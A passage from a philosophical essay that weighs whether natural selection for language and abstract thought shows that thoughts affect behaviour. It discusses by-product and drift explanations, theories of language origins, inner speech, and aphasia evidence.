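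The premise is more doubtful for abstract thought. Some psychologists report that unconscious processes can carry out abstract thinking, planning and problem-solving, and Ran Hassin proposed in 2013 that they can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can. Other psychologists dispute this. If Hassin is right, abstract thought does not strictly require awareness, but C still would not follow. Mathieson points out that an unconscious process may be enough to produce some behaviour on one occasion but not on every occasion, and Hassin denies that consciousness plays no role. A defender of the selection argument could therefore use a weaker premise, that awareness made thinking more effective and selection favoured the improvement. This premise would refute C, but it is a claim about what awareness does, and experiments would have to establish it.

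The argument does not reach D. People who made plans in the evening and carried them out in the morning could have gained all the benefits of thinking, even if the intention they felt just before each movement did nothing. They could also have gained from talking. The experiments cited in favour of D bear on behaviour other than speech and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, do not purport to show that conscious episodes make no contribution to people's reports of them. To refute D, one would have to suppose that selection favoured felt intentions because they set off the acts they precede. Rival explanations include Wegner's suggestion that felt intentions help people keep track of what they have done, and the idea, which goes back to the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, that they come in time to stop an act the brain has already begun.

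The argument does not reach E either. Selection requires thinking to have helped on balance, but thinking could have helped less often, or less directly, than people now imagine.

| Claim | Premise the argument must add | Does the argument reach the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A: No mental state has any physical effect | None | Yes, if its original premises are true |
| B: Thoughts never have effects because of their content | Selection favoured thoughts for their content | Only with this premise, which defenders of B reject |
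| C: Thoughts never have effects because they are conscious | The capacity was useful partly because its thoughts were conscious | Only with this premise, which is plausible for access consciousness and doubtful for phenomenal quality |
| D: The intention felt just before an act does not cause it | Selection favoured the felt intention for setting off that act | No, because the feeling may have had other uses or none |
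| E: Thoughts guide action less than people suppose | Thoughts had to guide action as much as people suppose | No, because a smaller benefit would have been enough |

### Past selection and present acts

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows less about any particular person than it seems to, because selection works on averages. Suppose that in some ancestral population the capacity for thought reduced the number of children each woman who had it could raise by one per cent, because a bigger brain needs more food. Nineteen out of twenty such women got no benefit from it. The twentieth foresaw a drought, moved in time, and had twice as many children as she otherwise would have had. If women without the capacity had one surviving child each, twenty women with it would have had 20.79 between them. That is an advantage of almost four per cent, so the capacity would tend to spread. The advantage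 would still be about one and a half per cent if reasoning had led one of the other nineteen into a mistake that halved the number of her children.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument can hold even if thinking did not help most people who could think reproduce, and harmed one of them. The argument also does not require every kind of thought to have had effects, so daydreams might have had none as long as plans had some.

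People today have presumably inherited whatever connection between thinking and acting that selection favoured. Popper suggested regarding the mind as "analogous to a bodily organ", a fair comparison that also shows the limit of the inference. Blood clots because clotting kept our ancestors from bleeding to death, and a doctor can rely on a healthy patient's blood to clot. But if someone cuts her finger and bandages it tightly, she cannot tell from the history of clotting whether the clot or the bandage stopped the blood. Similarly, one can expect people's plans to lead to action fairly often without knowing whether a given plan led to a given act.

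The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. A man wants to see his mistress and knows he can arrange it by phoning her. He also wants to be rid of this desire, and believes that phoning his psychiatrist would help. He walks to the phone. He has two reasons for doing so, and perhaps only one of them moved him. An evolutionary history of the human capacity for thought would be the same whichever reason it was.

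His own opinion about which thoughts he acts on is some evidence, but not conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people explained their judgements by reasons that were not the actual causes. Selection for thinking does not guarantee that people can tell which of their thoughts they acted on. To find out which thoughts this man acts on, one would have to watch what he does when one of his possible reasons is absent, for example whether he still goes to the phone when he knows the psychiatrist's office is closed.

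## Could the capacity have evolved without being selected?

The selection argument assumes that natural selection favoured the capacity for language and abstract thought. If it did not, the argument fails even against Huxley's epiphenomenalism. The assumption needs evidence, because traits sometimes become universal without ever being useful.

### The polar bear's coat

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. He thought it obvious that she would learn something new when she first saw colours, and concluded that physical science leaves out the felt qualities of experience. He also argued that these qualities might have no physical effects, so he had to explain how they could have evolved.

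Polar bears evolved thick coats because the warmth helps them survive. A thick coat is also heavy, and its weight slows the bear down. The heaviness is therefore an evolved trait that does not help the bear survive. This is consistent with Darwin's theory, because the bear cannot have the warmth without the weight, and the warmth helps it more than the weight harms it. Jackson concluded that the theory gives us reason to expect only that an evolved trait either helps survival or is a by-product of something that does. He thought felt qualities were by-products of very useful brain processes.

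C. D. Broad gave much the same answer in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* in 1925. He imagined two animals whose brains are equally complex, only one of which has a mind. If minds make no difference to behaviour, the two animals have the same chance of leaving descendants, and selection does not favour the one with the mind. Broad accepted this but denied that it mattered. A mind that makes no difference does no harm either, so selection will not remove it, and a mind of a certain kind may follow inevitably from a brain of a certain complexity. There is then no need to "invoke natural selection twice over", once for the brain and once for the mind. Broad saw no reason to deny that the mind moves the body, but he thought the evolutionary argument for that view was a bad one.

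Broad overstated his case when he called selection a purely negative process that only eliminates, and said that it does not explain the growth in complexity of anything whatever. Selection does not produce new variants, but when it spreads one improvement through a population, the next improvement has many more carriers in which to occur. This makes complex organs such as eyes far more probable than they would otherwise be. Broad's reply depends only on the claim that minds come with brains, so it works without the overstatement.

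Jackson's comparison is also imperfect, because the weight of a coat does have an effect, which is to slow the bear. The example shows that a trait can spread without being useful. The rest of his argument relied on the idea that a felt quality could accompany a brain process as reliably as weight accompanies thickness. He applied this only to felt qualities, took no position on whether mental states in general have no effects, and allowed that felt qualities might affect other mental states. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson explains that he changed his mind about Mary and came to think that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red things from the physical facts, but the point about the bear doesn't depend on his argument about Mary.

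### Traits that come along with others

A useless trait can accompany a useful one in several ways. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome, called linked genes, usually pass to a child together, so a variant that does nothing can spread because a neighbouring one is useful. A single gene can also affect several parts of the body, which is called pleiotropy. The variant that makes some cats white also leaves many of them deaf, because it disrupts a type of cell that both the coat and the inner ear need. Finally, a developmental constraint may make it impossible for a body to grow one feature without another. The nerve fibres of the human eye run across the inner surface of the retina and leave through a hole in it. The hole has no light-sensitive cells, so everyone has a useless blind spot.

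Some of these ties are easier to break than others. Chromosomes exchange segments when the body makes eggs and sperm, so even close neighbours separate in the end. How much this matters depends on whether the by-product does harm. Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, imagine a species with useful horns that happen to be white, which makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the horns could have been another colour, selection will in time replace the white ones. If the species can only grow horns out of white material, the whiteness will stay for as long as the horns are worth the extra danger. (This Robinson is not William Robinson, the defender of epiphenomenalism.)

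Epiphenomenalists normally suppose that, by a law of nature, a certain sort of brain process always produces a certain thought. Linked genes would not tie the two together reliably enough, because if separate genes were responsible for the useful brain process and for the thought, some people would by now have inherited one without the other.

### What drift can do

A trait can also become universal by chance, through genetic drift. Some people have more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, so the share of each genetic variant changes at random from one generation to the next, and occasionally a variant reaches 100 per cent. In an example from Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, a volcano erupts and kills most of the striped animals in a population because they happen to be grazing on its side, and the unstriped ones take over.

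Population geneticists can calculate how likely such an outcome is. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura did much of the work, and Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, starts from the observation that a new variant's success depends on chance as well as on selection. The Biology Project's *bioMath*, a set of teaching materials, gives the formula that he and Tomoko Ohta used:

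u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

Here u is the probability that a new variant, starting as a single copy, eventually replaces all the others. N is the number of breeding individuals. The advantage of having one copy is s, so if s is 0.001, carriers have on average 1,001 surviving children for every 1,000 non-carriers have. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, put N for ancient human populations at no more than about 10,000 to 15,000, and 10,000 is a convenient figure.

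The first case is a variant that makes no difference, so s is zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, but as s shrinks towards zero, u approaches 2s/(4Ns), which is 1/(2N), or 0.00005. This is because each person has two copies of the gene, so the population contains 20,000 copies, and if none has an advantage, each is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend.

If s is +0.001, the top of the fraction is about 0.002 and the bottom is almost exactly 1, so u is about 0.002. That is forty times the neutral figure, but 499 out of 500 such variants still disappear. If s is −0.001, the top is about −0.002 and the bottom is 1 − e^40, or about −2.4 × 10^17, so the probability is about 10^(−20). If one such mutation arose in every generation of 25 years, the average wait for one that spread to everybody would be about 3 × 10^21 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10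 years old.

Drift is more powerful in small populations, and de Boer and colleagues mention a period around 140,000 years ago when there were only some hundreds of breeding individuals. The formula gives these probabilities for a population of 10,000 and one of 500:

| Effect of one copy on number of surviving children | N = 10,000 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% more | 0.002 | 0.0023 |
| None | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
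| 0.1% fewer | 10^(−20) | 0.0003 |
| 1% fewer | 10^(−175) | 4 × 10^(−11) |

In the smaller population, a very slightly harmful variant is nearly a third as likely as a neutral one to spread to everyone, so a capacity that didn't affect behaviour might have spread if it reduced reproduction only very slightly. It would have had no realistic chance if its bearers had 1% fewer children.

Drift is also slow. A neutral variant that becomes universal takes 4N generations on average to do so, where N is the effective population size, according to Frozen Evolution's *Effective size of the population*. For 10,000 people this is a million years, more than three times as long as our species has existed. For 500 people it would be about 50,000 years, if the population stayed that small throughout. The capacity for language may be older than our species, so these figures do not rule drift out, but they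 make it a poor explanation of anything recent. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini argue that a trait that spreads by drift need not reach everybody, so if feeling spread this way, some people may have none and behave just like the rest of us.

### Who pays for an idle thought

So a capacity that had drawbacks and did nothing useful could not have spread by itself. Jackson's reply still holds, because the weight of the polar bear's coat did not spread by itself either, but along with the coat's warmth.

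Suppose a change in the brain helps its bearers plan, raising their number of surviving children by 0.3 per cent, but unavoidably brings with it an idle trait that lowers the number by 0.1 per cent. Selection acts on the net advantage of 0.2 per cent, and the formula gives the change a probability of about 0.004 of spreading, compared with about 0.006 without the idle trait. The idle trait makes the useful change a third less likely to spread, but if the change does spread, the idle trait spreads with it.

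This works only if the planning and the burden stay linked. A later mutation that kept the planning and dropped the burden would have an advantage of 0.1 per cent, so one in 500 such mutations would spread through the population. If they arose once every ten generations, the average wait for a successful one would be 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years. Someone who holds that thinking is a burdensome by-product therefore has to explain why no such mutation was possible. Jackson could explain this for the bear, since fur was the only insulation available.

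An epiphenomenalist has an easier answer, because she holds that thoughts have no physical effects and so cannot reduce an animal's chances of survival. The brain needs energy, but she will say that the same tissue guides speech and movement, which helps survival enough to make up for the energy it uses. Drift would be a problem for her only if producing thoughts took extra tissue with no other use, and she has no reason to suppose that it does.

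### Is feeling a by-product?

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini have worked out the by-product reply most fully, though only for phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. They propose that it is either a by-product of complex brains or a functionless accident. A great deal of mental work goes on unconsciously, and computers play chess and solve problems apparently without feeling anything, which counts against suggestions that feeling exists to support learning, reasoning or voluntary action.

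They do not claim to have proved this. They concede that feeling may be how creatures like us happen to do certain things, just as our cells use DNA to copy themselves although another molecule might have served. They also discuss people having complex partial seizures, who may go on driving or playing the piano but seem unable to make important decisions or form new plans. Although this looks like evidence that planning requires consciousness, they reply that the seizure may disable both, in which case the loss of one would not explain the loss of the other.

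Calling feeling a by-product is different from epiphenomenalism, because a by-product can have effects. The outer layer of the brain is pinkish-grey, and that colour is presumably a by-product, yet it affects the light that bounces off the brain. An epiphenomenalist has to say that feeling is a by-product or an accident, but someone can call it a by-product and still hold that it has effects, so long as those effects never helped anyone survive or reproduce.

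Robinson, Maley and Piccinini set conditions for calling a trait a by-product, so that the label doesn't apply to every unexplained trait. The harm done by a long-lasting by-product must not outweigh the benefit of the trait it comes with. It should lack an obvious use or a plausible route by which selection could have produced it, and preferably both. It also helps to have some idea of what it is a by-product of. They think feeling qualifies, because its use is disputed and it may arise, by a law of nature, in any sufficiently complex information-processing system.

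The weak point is the condition about use, because people are often slow to discover what a trait is for. Biologists once thought that the inward wiring of the retina was an unfortunate accident, but Robinson, Maley and Piccinini report that most now think it has a function. Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, give the similar example of the ampullae of Lorenzini, small globular organs around a shark's head. Biologists studied them for years before learning that they help sharks find prey buried in mud, but no one suggested in that time that they had no function, because they were so complex.

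Nichols and Grantham argue that feeling is complex in the same way. They compare it to the lateral line of fish, a row of sense organs along the body that feed into a single nerve. Biologists judged the lateral line an adaptation before they knew that it registers currents and pressure waves. Such a structure takes energy to build and tends to decay when it stops being useful. One group of hagfish, which spend much of their time buried in clay or silt, has lost its lateral line entirely.

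Nichols and Grantham's evidence that feeling has a comparable structure comes from brain injuries. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well about what is there. There are similar cases for touch and hearing, and some people who say they see only black and white can still tell some colours apart. In each case one kind of information fails to reach consciousness while other kinds still do. They infer that many separate channels feed one system. They conclude that the system is probably an adaptation, that it probably integrates information for use in reasoning and action, and that epiphenomenalism is false.

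Robinson, Maley and Piccinini reply that the brain may do the integrating unconsciously and feeling may come afterwards. Nichols and Grantham had anticipated a similar objection, and answered that anyone who thinks feeling gets its complexity from another system has to show that the other system exists. But the reply seems right on this point, because a by-product doesn't need a system of its own, just as a tree doesn't need a separate part to cast its shadow. The injuries are good evidence of complicated pathways in the brain, and the pathways are probably adaptations, but this leaves open whether feeling contributes anything. Nichols and Grantham also assume that consciousness affects what patients report, and say that they are not addressing epiphenomenalists who deny this. Huxley's view implies that consciousness has no such effect.

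### From feeling to thought

The by-product proposal is much weaker when applied to thought. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini say that cognitive processes clearly have important biological functions, and that they are asking only about feeling. Thinking fails their condition about use, since foreseeing a drought or explaining where the water is could help people survive. The example of computers also counts against applying the proposal to thought. A chess program that feels nothing suggests that feeling is unnecessary for choosing a good move, but the program still has to compute what its opponent might do, which resembles thinking.

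The argument from complexity is stronger for language than for feeling. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom put it forward in 1990, and Nichols and Grantham adopt a modified version. Understanding a sentence involves recognising the sounds, looking up the words and working out the grammar. There is evidence that separate mechanisms do some of this. For example, people with one kind of brain damage have particular trouble with grammar. The mechanisms work together quickly and smoothly. Unlike with feeling, everyone agrees on what the parts achieve together, so there is no need to infer a function from the structure alone.

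Biologists also look for evidence of selection by comparing species. Chimpanzees have far larger testes than gorillas, and female chimpanzees often mate with several males. Primates in general show the same pattern, which is good evidence that large testes are an adaptation to competition between males' sperm. The method needs related species that differ in both the trait and their way of life. It is of little help with feeling, because nobody can tell reliably which animals have it, or with human language, because only one living species has it. The case for selection therefore has to rest mainly on how the capacity is built.

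### The marks of adaptation

In 1966 the biologist George Williams proposed that an adaptation can be recognised by the precision, economy and efficiency with which it achieves an effect. According to Klein, Donald Symons added complexity and the constancy of the effect to these criteria in 1990, and Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews included specificity, proficiency and reliable development in 2002.

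Klein illustrates precision with the Australian triggerplant. The flower's sexual organs sit in a column bent down below the petals. When an insect lands, its weight releases the column, which swings up and dabs the insect with pollen. This works only if the column has the right length and weight and the petals have the right shape and thickness. Many slightly different flowers would miss the insect, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the parts fit for no reason.

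Spoken language has most of these marks. Children develop it reliably without lessons, and small differences in sound or word order change the meaning in precise ways. Economy is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much brain tissue a system that does the same job would need.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould suggested that reading is a by-product of having a large brain. This is very likely true, since writing is only about five thousand years old and until recently most people could not read. Yet reading is a complex skill that coordinates sight, memory and language, so learning can assemble a complex skill out of parts that selection favoured for other reasons. Unlike language, reading does not develop reliably, since children do not learn it without teaching, and this is a sign that it is a by-product. If language also turned out to be a by-product, the selection argument would lose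 a premise, but its conclusion could still be true. What people read affects what they do, so a by-product can have enormous effects on behaviour.

If the capacity for language arose without selection, something else must explain why its parts fit together. Drift is common, and Kimura argued that most of the genetic differences between species are neutral, as the review *Molecular Population Genetics* explains. But drift does not favour variants that work well together. Suppose the capacity depends on ten particular variants, each arising once and spreading independently of the others. If each gives an advantage of 0.1 per cent as it appears, it is forty times as likely to spread as a neutral variant. All ten are then 40^10, or about 10^16, times as likely to spread as ten neutral variants.

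A by-product account is a better explanation than drift, because selection could have favoured each part for another use, such as hearing or breath control. It would still have to explain how the parts became adjusted to one another, and why that adjustment has lasted when traits that selection doesn't maintain can disappear, as the hagfish's lateral line did. The natural answer is that people who understood speech better had more surviving children, but that would mean language was selected for.

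The argument would be weaker if the core of language had only one part. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky hold that it does. They think one mutation produced a single operation, Merge, which joins two units, such as words, into a set that can itself be joined with others. A single neutral mutation has one chance in 20,000 of becoming universal by drift, which is small but not absurd. Berwick and Chomsky, however, think the mutation gave its bearers a great advantage in thinking, and they do not claim that it spread by drift.

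De Boer and colleagues tested that proposal by asking how probable it is that such a mutation would both occur and spread. Very beneficial mutations spread easily but hardly ever occur. They simulated a population of 1,500 in which the complete capacity doubled its bearers' number of offspring. A single mutation almost never produced the whole gain. Typically a fairly small number of mutations produced it together, and in nearly every run at least one gave an advantage of between 10 and 40 per cent. The estimate of how rare large benefits are comes from a small set of data on viruses, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The simulations also assume that the mutations were useful, so they show how selection would probably have built the capacity but cannot by themselves show that it did.

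The best evidence that the capacity was selected remains the coordination of its parts. An epiphenomenalist, who holds that thoughts have no effect on behaviour, can accept this evidence because the parts are mechanisms in the brain. On this view, thoughts are intricate only because the brain processes that produce them are intricate.

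## What did language and abstract thought do for the people who first had them?

The selection argument has so far treated language and abstract thought as a single capacity, but selection may have favoured them at different times and for different reasons, or favoured only one. It is hard to find out what either did for the first people who had it, because brains do not fossilise and the date of the first language is uncertain. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) puts the appearance of language anywhere between 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ago. Theories about its first use therefore rest mostly on what language is like now. They differ on what the benefit was, and so on when language first changed behaviour.

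### Telling people things

The most conventional theory is that selection favoured language because it let people tell one another things. Pinker and Bloom (1990) gave a well-known defence of this theory in *Natural language and natural selection*. They argued that grammar lets a speaker turn a thought with several parts, such as who did what to whom, into sounds that come one at a time, and lets a listener recover the parts. They were answering Gould and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had both suggested that language might be a side effect of something else, such as a bigger brain.

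Gould and Richard Lewontin had compared such side effects to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the triangular spaces left over where a dome sits on rounded arches. Pinker and Bloom agree that the arches explain the spaces, but point out that they don't explain the mosaics there, one of which shows a man pouring water from a pitcher. In the same way, a large brain may have provided room for language, but that would not explain the intricate structure of grammar.

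They also note that the human vocal tract suits speech but is somewhat worse for breathing and swallowing. Selection is unlikely to have kept this arrangement if talking had been useless. This is good evidence that speech sounds were useful, but weaker evidence that grammar was, because people could have used a large spoken vocabulary without any grammar.

Language let people exchange knowledge, which, as Pinker (2010) points out in *The cognitive niche*, is unusually easy to share. Unlike someone who gives away a fish, someone who teaches a neighbour to fish keeps what they shared. Teaching takes little effort, and the neighbour may return the favour. Grammar also greatly increases what people can say. With about ten choices for each next word, there are 10^20 possible sentences of twenty words.

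On this theory, language affects the behaviour of both speaker and listener. If a woman tells her sister that the far spring still has water, and the sister walks there, the telling and the walking are both behaviour. An epiphenomenalist can accept this, along with Popper's remark that even a primitive language must have helped its speakers.

Children also learn language from the speech they hear. Some deaf children of hearing parents go for years with little or no language, because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. A language that nobody ever spoke, signed or wrote would disappear with the first people who had it. Pinker notes that people can invent words and rules without an established community to learn from, but they still have to pool them by using them with each other. So any particular language has to affect behaviour to survive, whether or not selection favoured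 the capacity for language.

### Thinking to oneself

This point about learning does not apply to an inborn ability that people use only in their heads, which is roughly what Chomsky thinks language was at first. *Wandering tales* (Corballis, 2013) quotes Chomsky's 2010 account, in which a mutation produced Merge, the joining operation, in one member of a small group from which everyone alive descends. In his account, the mutation gave this person, whom he calls Prometheus, a new way of thinking, and expressing the thoughts in sounds was a secondary development.

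This theory avoids a problem with the communication theory, which is that the first person with a new grammatical ability would have had no listeners who shared it. The problem is less serious if grammar evolved in small steps, as Pinker and Bloom believe, because listeners can often guess what a slightly unfamiliar sentence means.

But if Prometheus never spoke in the new way, his new thoughts could have helped him only by changing his other behaviour. Suppose he worked out that the stream would dry up before the figs ripened. He might then have had more surviving children than his neighbours, but only if he moved camp in time. So a private language of thought could spread by selection only if better planning led to different action. On the communication theory, an epiphenomenalist can credit speech with the benefit, but here she has to credit the brain processes that accompany private planning.

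Berwick and Chomsky think the new ability helped the people who first had it. But Watumull (2024) argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language, like art and mathematics, has no purpose. He thinks its structure follows from mathematical law, as a snowflake's does, and that it creates thoughts rather than expressing thoughts that already exist.

If Watumull is right about structure, the elegance of grammar is no evidence that selection shaped it. But the capacity for grammar would still have had to spread. Snowflakes form whenever the air is cold and damp enough, whereas a mutation in one person reaches everybody only if that person's descendants replace everybody else's. According to Dessalles (2020), in *Language*, even writers who think the language faculty arose by chance usually suppose that it became universal because it was useful. The selection argument needs only the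 claim about why it became universal, not the one about how it arose.

Chomsky has also argued that language seems poorly suited to communication because most words have several meanings. Fedorenko and her co-authors reply that ambiguity is even harder to explain if people use language for thinking, because their thoughts do not seem ambiguous to them. Ambiguity is useful in conversation because a language can give its short, easy words several meanings, and listeners can usually tell from the context which one the speaker intends.

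Other features of languages also suit communication. Sentences are harder to produce and understand when related words are far apart. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13. If English put its verbs after their objects but kept prepositions before their nouns, the total would be 22. Languages rarely combine those two word orders. In data from 37 languages, the distances were shorter than they would be if the words came in random order.

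These findings show that people's need to understand one another has shaped languages, but they do not explain why the capacity for language spread. Languages change over centuries of use while the genes stay much the same. Chomsky could agree that talking shaped spoken languages and still hold that Merge began as a way of thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claim about the origin of language, since a trait can evolve for one use and later serve another.

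### Getting noticed

Dessalles thinks that most theories make language look too obviously useful. If sharing information were such a benefit, other apes should have evolved language too. Dessalles disagrees with biologists who reply that evolution is slow. He argues that selection can transform a trait in a few hundred or a few thousand generations. Chimpanzees have had far longer, so they are probably not on the way to language. No small change would improve the way they already communicate. The advantage of language must then have depended on something peculiar to our ancestors' circumstances.

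Dessalles also asks what speakers gain. People compete to share information, sometimes struggling to be heard, although natural selection should favour those who keep useful information to themselves. He proposes that talk displays the speaker's alertness and knowledge, which were valuable to our ancestors because they faced a kind of insecurity that other primates did not.

On this theory, language affects behaviour by changing how listeners treat the speaker. A display helps nobody unless others respond to it, for example by preferring the company of someone who notices things. What the speaker says still matters, because someone who keeps reporting lions that aren't there shows that he is a poor observer.

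Pinker offers answers to both puzzles. He argues that our ancestors had hands free for making tools, ate meat and lived in groups, and that this combination made intelligence and language unusually valuable. Speakers benefit because listeners repay them, and they gain nothing by informing an enemy. This explains well why friends exchange useful news, but it explains less well why they interrupt each other to do it. The two theories are compatible, since someone who gives good information may gain both favours and a reputation.

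### Talking to oneself

Many people experience part of their thinking as a voice in their heads. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had people wear headphones that bleeped at random moments and note what was going through their minds. Most of them reported inner speech at more than half of the bleeps, though his samples were small. If language only serves to communicate thoughts, this voice would seem to contribute little to thinking.

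Carruthers, in *Thinking in language?*, compares inner speech to mental pictures. Most people probably have to picture a capital A before they can say that it encloses a triangle. The visual system evolved for seeing, but people also use it to solve problems, and the system for understanding speech could have acquired a second use in the same way. When someone says a sentence silently, she hears it in her imagination and understands it, which makes the thought conscious. She can then question it, reject it, or decide to act as if it were true. Carruthers adds that people acquire habits of inference and action that depend on such sentences occurring to them. For example, a climber might check a rope because she has said to herself "never trust a wet rope".

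In this example the inner sentence causes the act, so inner speech affects behaviour directly. A more modest explanation is that inner speech only helps people remember what they are thinking about. Carruthers objects that people talk to themselves just as much when they are daydreaming and have nothing to remember. This is not a strong objection, since a useful habit may continue when it isn't needed, as when someone hums a tune she once learned in order to remember a list.

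Carruthers says he is defending a possibility, not a complete model of the mind. His account also doesn't explain why language spread. People may have first used sentences to talk to others and only later discovered that they could talk to themselves. The benefits of inner speech would then have added to those of conversation.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe it could not explain the human intellect. He argued in 1870 that selection gives a species only what it needs. In his view, hunter-gatherers had no use for algebra or philosophy, so selection should have left them with a brain "a few degrees superior to that of an ape", but their brains were hardly inferior to a philosopher's. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human development. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer*, a paper on cave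 art and the origins of language, notes that music and the arts also puzzled him.

Few scientists now accept Wallace's conclusion, but the puzzle remains. If abstract thought was useless to the people in whom it evolved, selection did not favour it for its effects, and the selection argument does not apply to it, even if it works for language. More recently, *The evolution of language by sexual selection* observes that human intelligence seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah required. If people chose mates for such abilities, as the title suggests, the abilities would still have affected behaviour, because nobody can choose a partner for an ability that never shows.

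Pinker argues that foragers need to reason a great deal. Almost everything an animal can eat is part of another living thing that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. People overcome these defences by working out how they operate. They can invent a new trap in an afternoon, while their prey need many generations to evolve a response. Pinker calls this way of living the cognitive niche.

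He illustrates it with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They light a slow-burning piece of old termite nest there, fan the smoke inside, watch for it to rise from the other entrances, and seal those with earth. Once, after several holes had failed to reach the animal, a hunter knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface. They marked the spot where they heard the knot, measured the vine along the ground to follow the line of the burrow, and found the armadillo on the next attempt.

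The hunters could not see the armadillo, and their plan depended on general truths about smoke, sound and distance. This kind of abstract thought is plainly useful and very different from what a gorilla does.

Even with this knowledge around them, people take a long time to become good hunters. According to figures Pinker cites, hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are eighteen, and their output peaks at thirty-two. So skill and knowledge seem to matter more than strength. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth more dangerous, which suggests that the benefits of intelligence outweighed these disadvantages.

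### From armadillos to algebra

Pinker also argues that people are less naturally gifted at mathematics and science than Wallace supposed. In most times and places, people have counted "one", "two" and "many" and estimated anything larger. Their untaught ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. People therefore have no inborn talent for algebra that selection would need to explain, but the fact that almost anyone can learn some still needs explaining.

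Pinker suggests that people can learn to think abstractly because they reuse old ways of thinking. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that a light went from green to red, a meeting went from three to four, and an inheritance went to Fred. The logic carries over with the words. Something that moves to a new place is there now and was not there before, and if Michael gives Lisa a book, she owns it now and did not own it before. A mind that can reason about position and force could in this way come to reason about quantities and causes in general. People could then combine such ideas to build up physics or law.

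Experiments and children's mistakes both suggest that people use spatial thinking for other subjects, rather than just repeating old idioms. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a word for place to talk about time, which she is unlikely to have copied from an adult. Experiments have found that spatial tasks interfere with thinking about time and possession.

They do not show that selection favoured the habit of extending ideas in this way. Pinker thinks it did, because the habit let people draw useful conclusions about subjects they had no ready-made way to reason about. The rival view is that mathematical ability is wholly a by-product of skills that selection favoured for other reasons, as reading very probably is. On this view, people who had a sense of quantity, a good memory and language needed no further change in the brain, and everything else came from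 culture.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, give some reason to think that culture contributed a great deal. Very few people, if any, could invent number words, but children learn them easily with the rest of their language. People who grow up without number words have difficulty representing exact quantities, even if they live among people who count. Lupyan and his co-authors compare people with large language models, computer systems that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text and can then perform a wide range of other tasks. They think both benefit from the ideas that earlier generations have stored in words. This would explain why Wallace found so little difference between a forager's brain and a philosopher's, since most of the difference between the two people would lie in what they had learned.

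Culture also complicates the case for the usefulness of reasoning. Bitter manioc, a root, contains enough cyanide to cause serious harm over time, even when nobody can taste it. People make it safe by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that communities have to maintain this practice despite individual intelligence. A clever cook who saw no point in the work and skipped it might slowly poison her family, so people who simply copied their elders would do better. Some of the benefits we might credit to abstract thought may therefore have come from imitation. But imitation spreads only what somebody has already discovered, and the same article gives an important role to individual learning, creativity and choosing whom to imitate.

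Studying genes would be a difficult way to decide between Pinker's view and its rival. Pinker predicts that many genes affecting intelligence will show signs of selection. But a gene that helped hunters reason about burrows would show the same signs whether or not selection had also favoured the ability to apply that reasoning to other subjects. Both sides agree that selection did not favour algebra for its own sake.

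### One capacity or two?

There is fairly good evidence that selection favoured language, mainly because its many parts work together so well. Whether this is also evidence about abstract thought depends on how closely the two abilities are connected. If people can reason only by using language, selection for one would largely have been selection for the other.

One source of evidence is aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Rosemary Varley studied a man who could no longer produce or understand sentences and had lost nearly all his verbs. He still drove and looked after the family's finances. When experimenters explained the tasks with nouns and mime, he also passed tests of whether he understood that other people can have false beliefs. Other people with severe aphasia can do mathematics and reason about causes. These kinds of reasoning can therefore be done without sentences.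 Conversely, Fedorenko and colleagues note that some people with intellectual disabilities have nearly normal language.

Logic is a harder case, because a logical argument looks so much like a series of sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both did little or no better than chance on tests of grammar, and had trouble, for example, working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task they saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to find the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 rules out of 25 and G.S. found 39 out of 40, which was normal for people without brain damage. On a task that involved completing patterns of shapes, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

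Kean and her colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults. The areas that respond to sentences responded only weakly to finding a rule, as opposed to applying one. They were active during logical arguments, because the participants had to read them, but no more so for difficult arguments than for easy ones. Finding rules engaged a network that people use for many demanding tasks, while the difficult arguments engaged a different set of areas.

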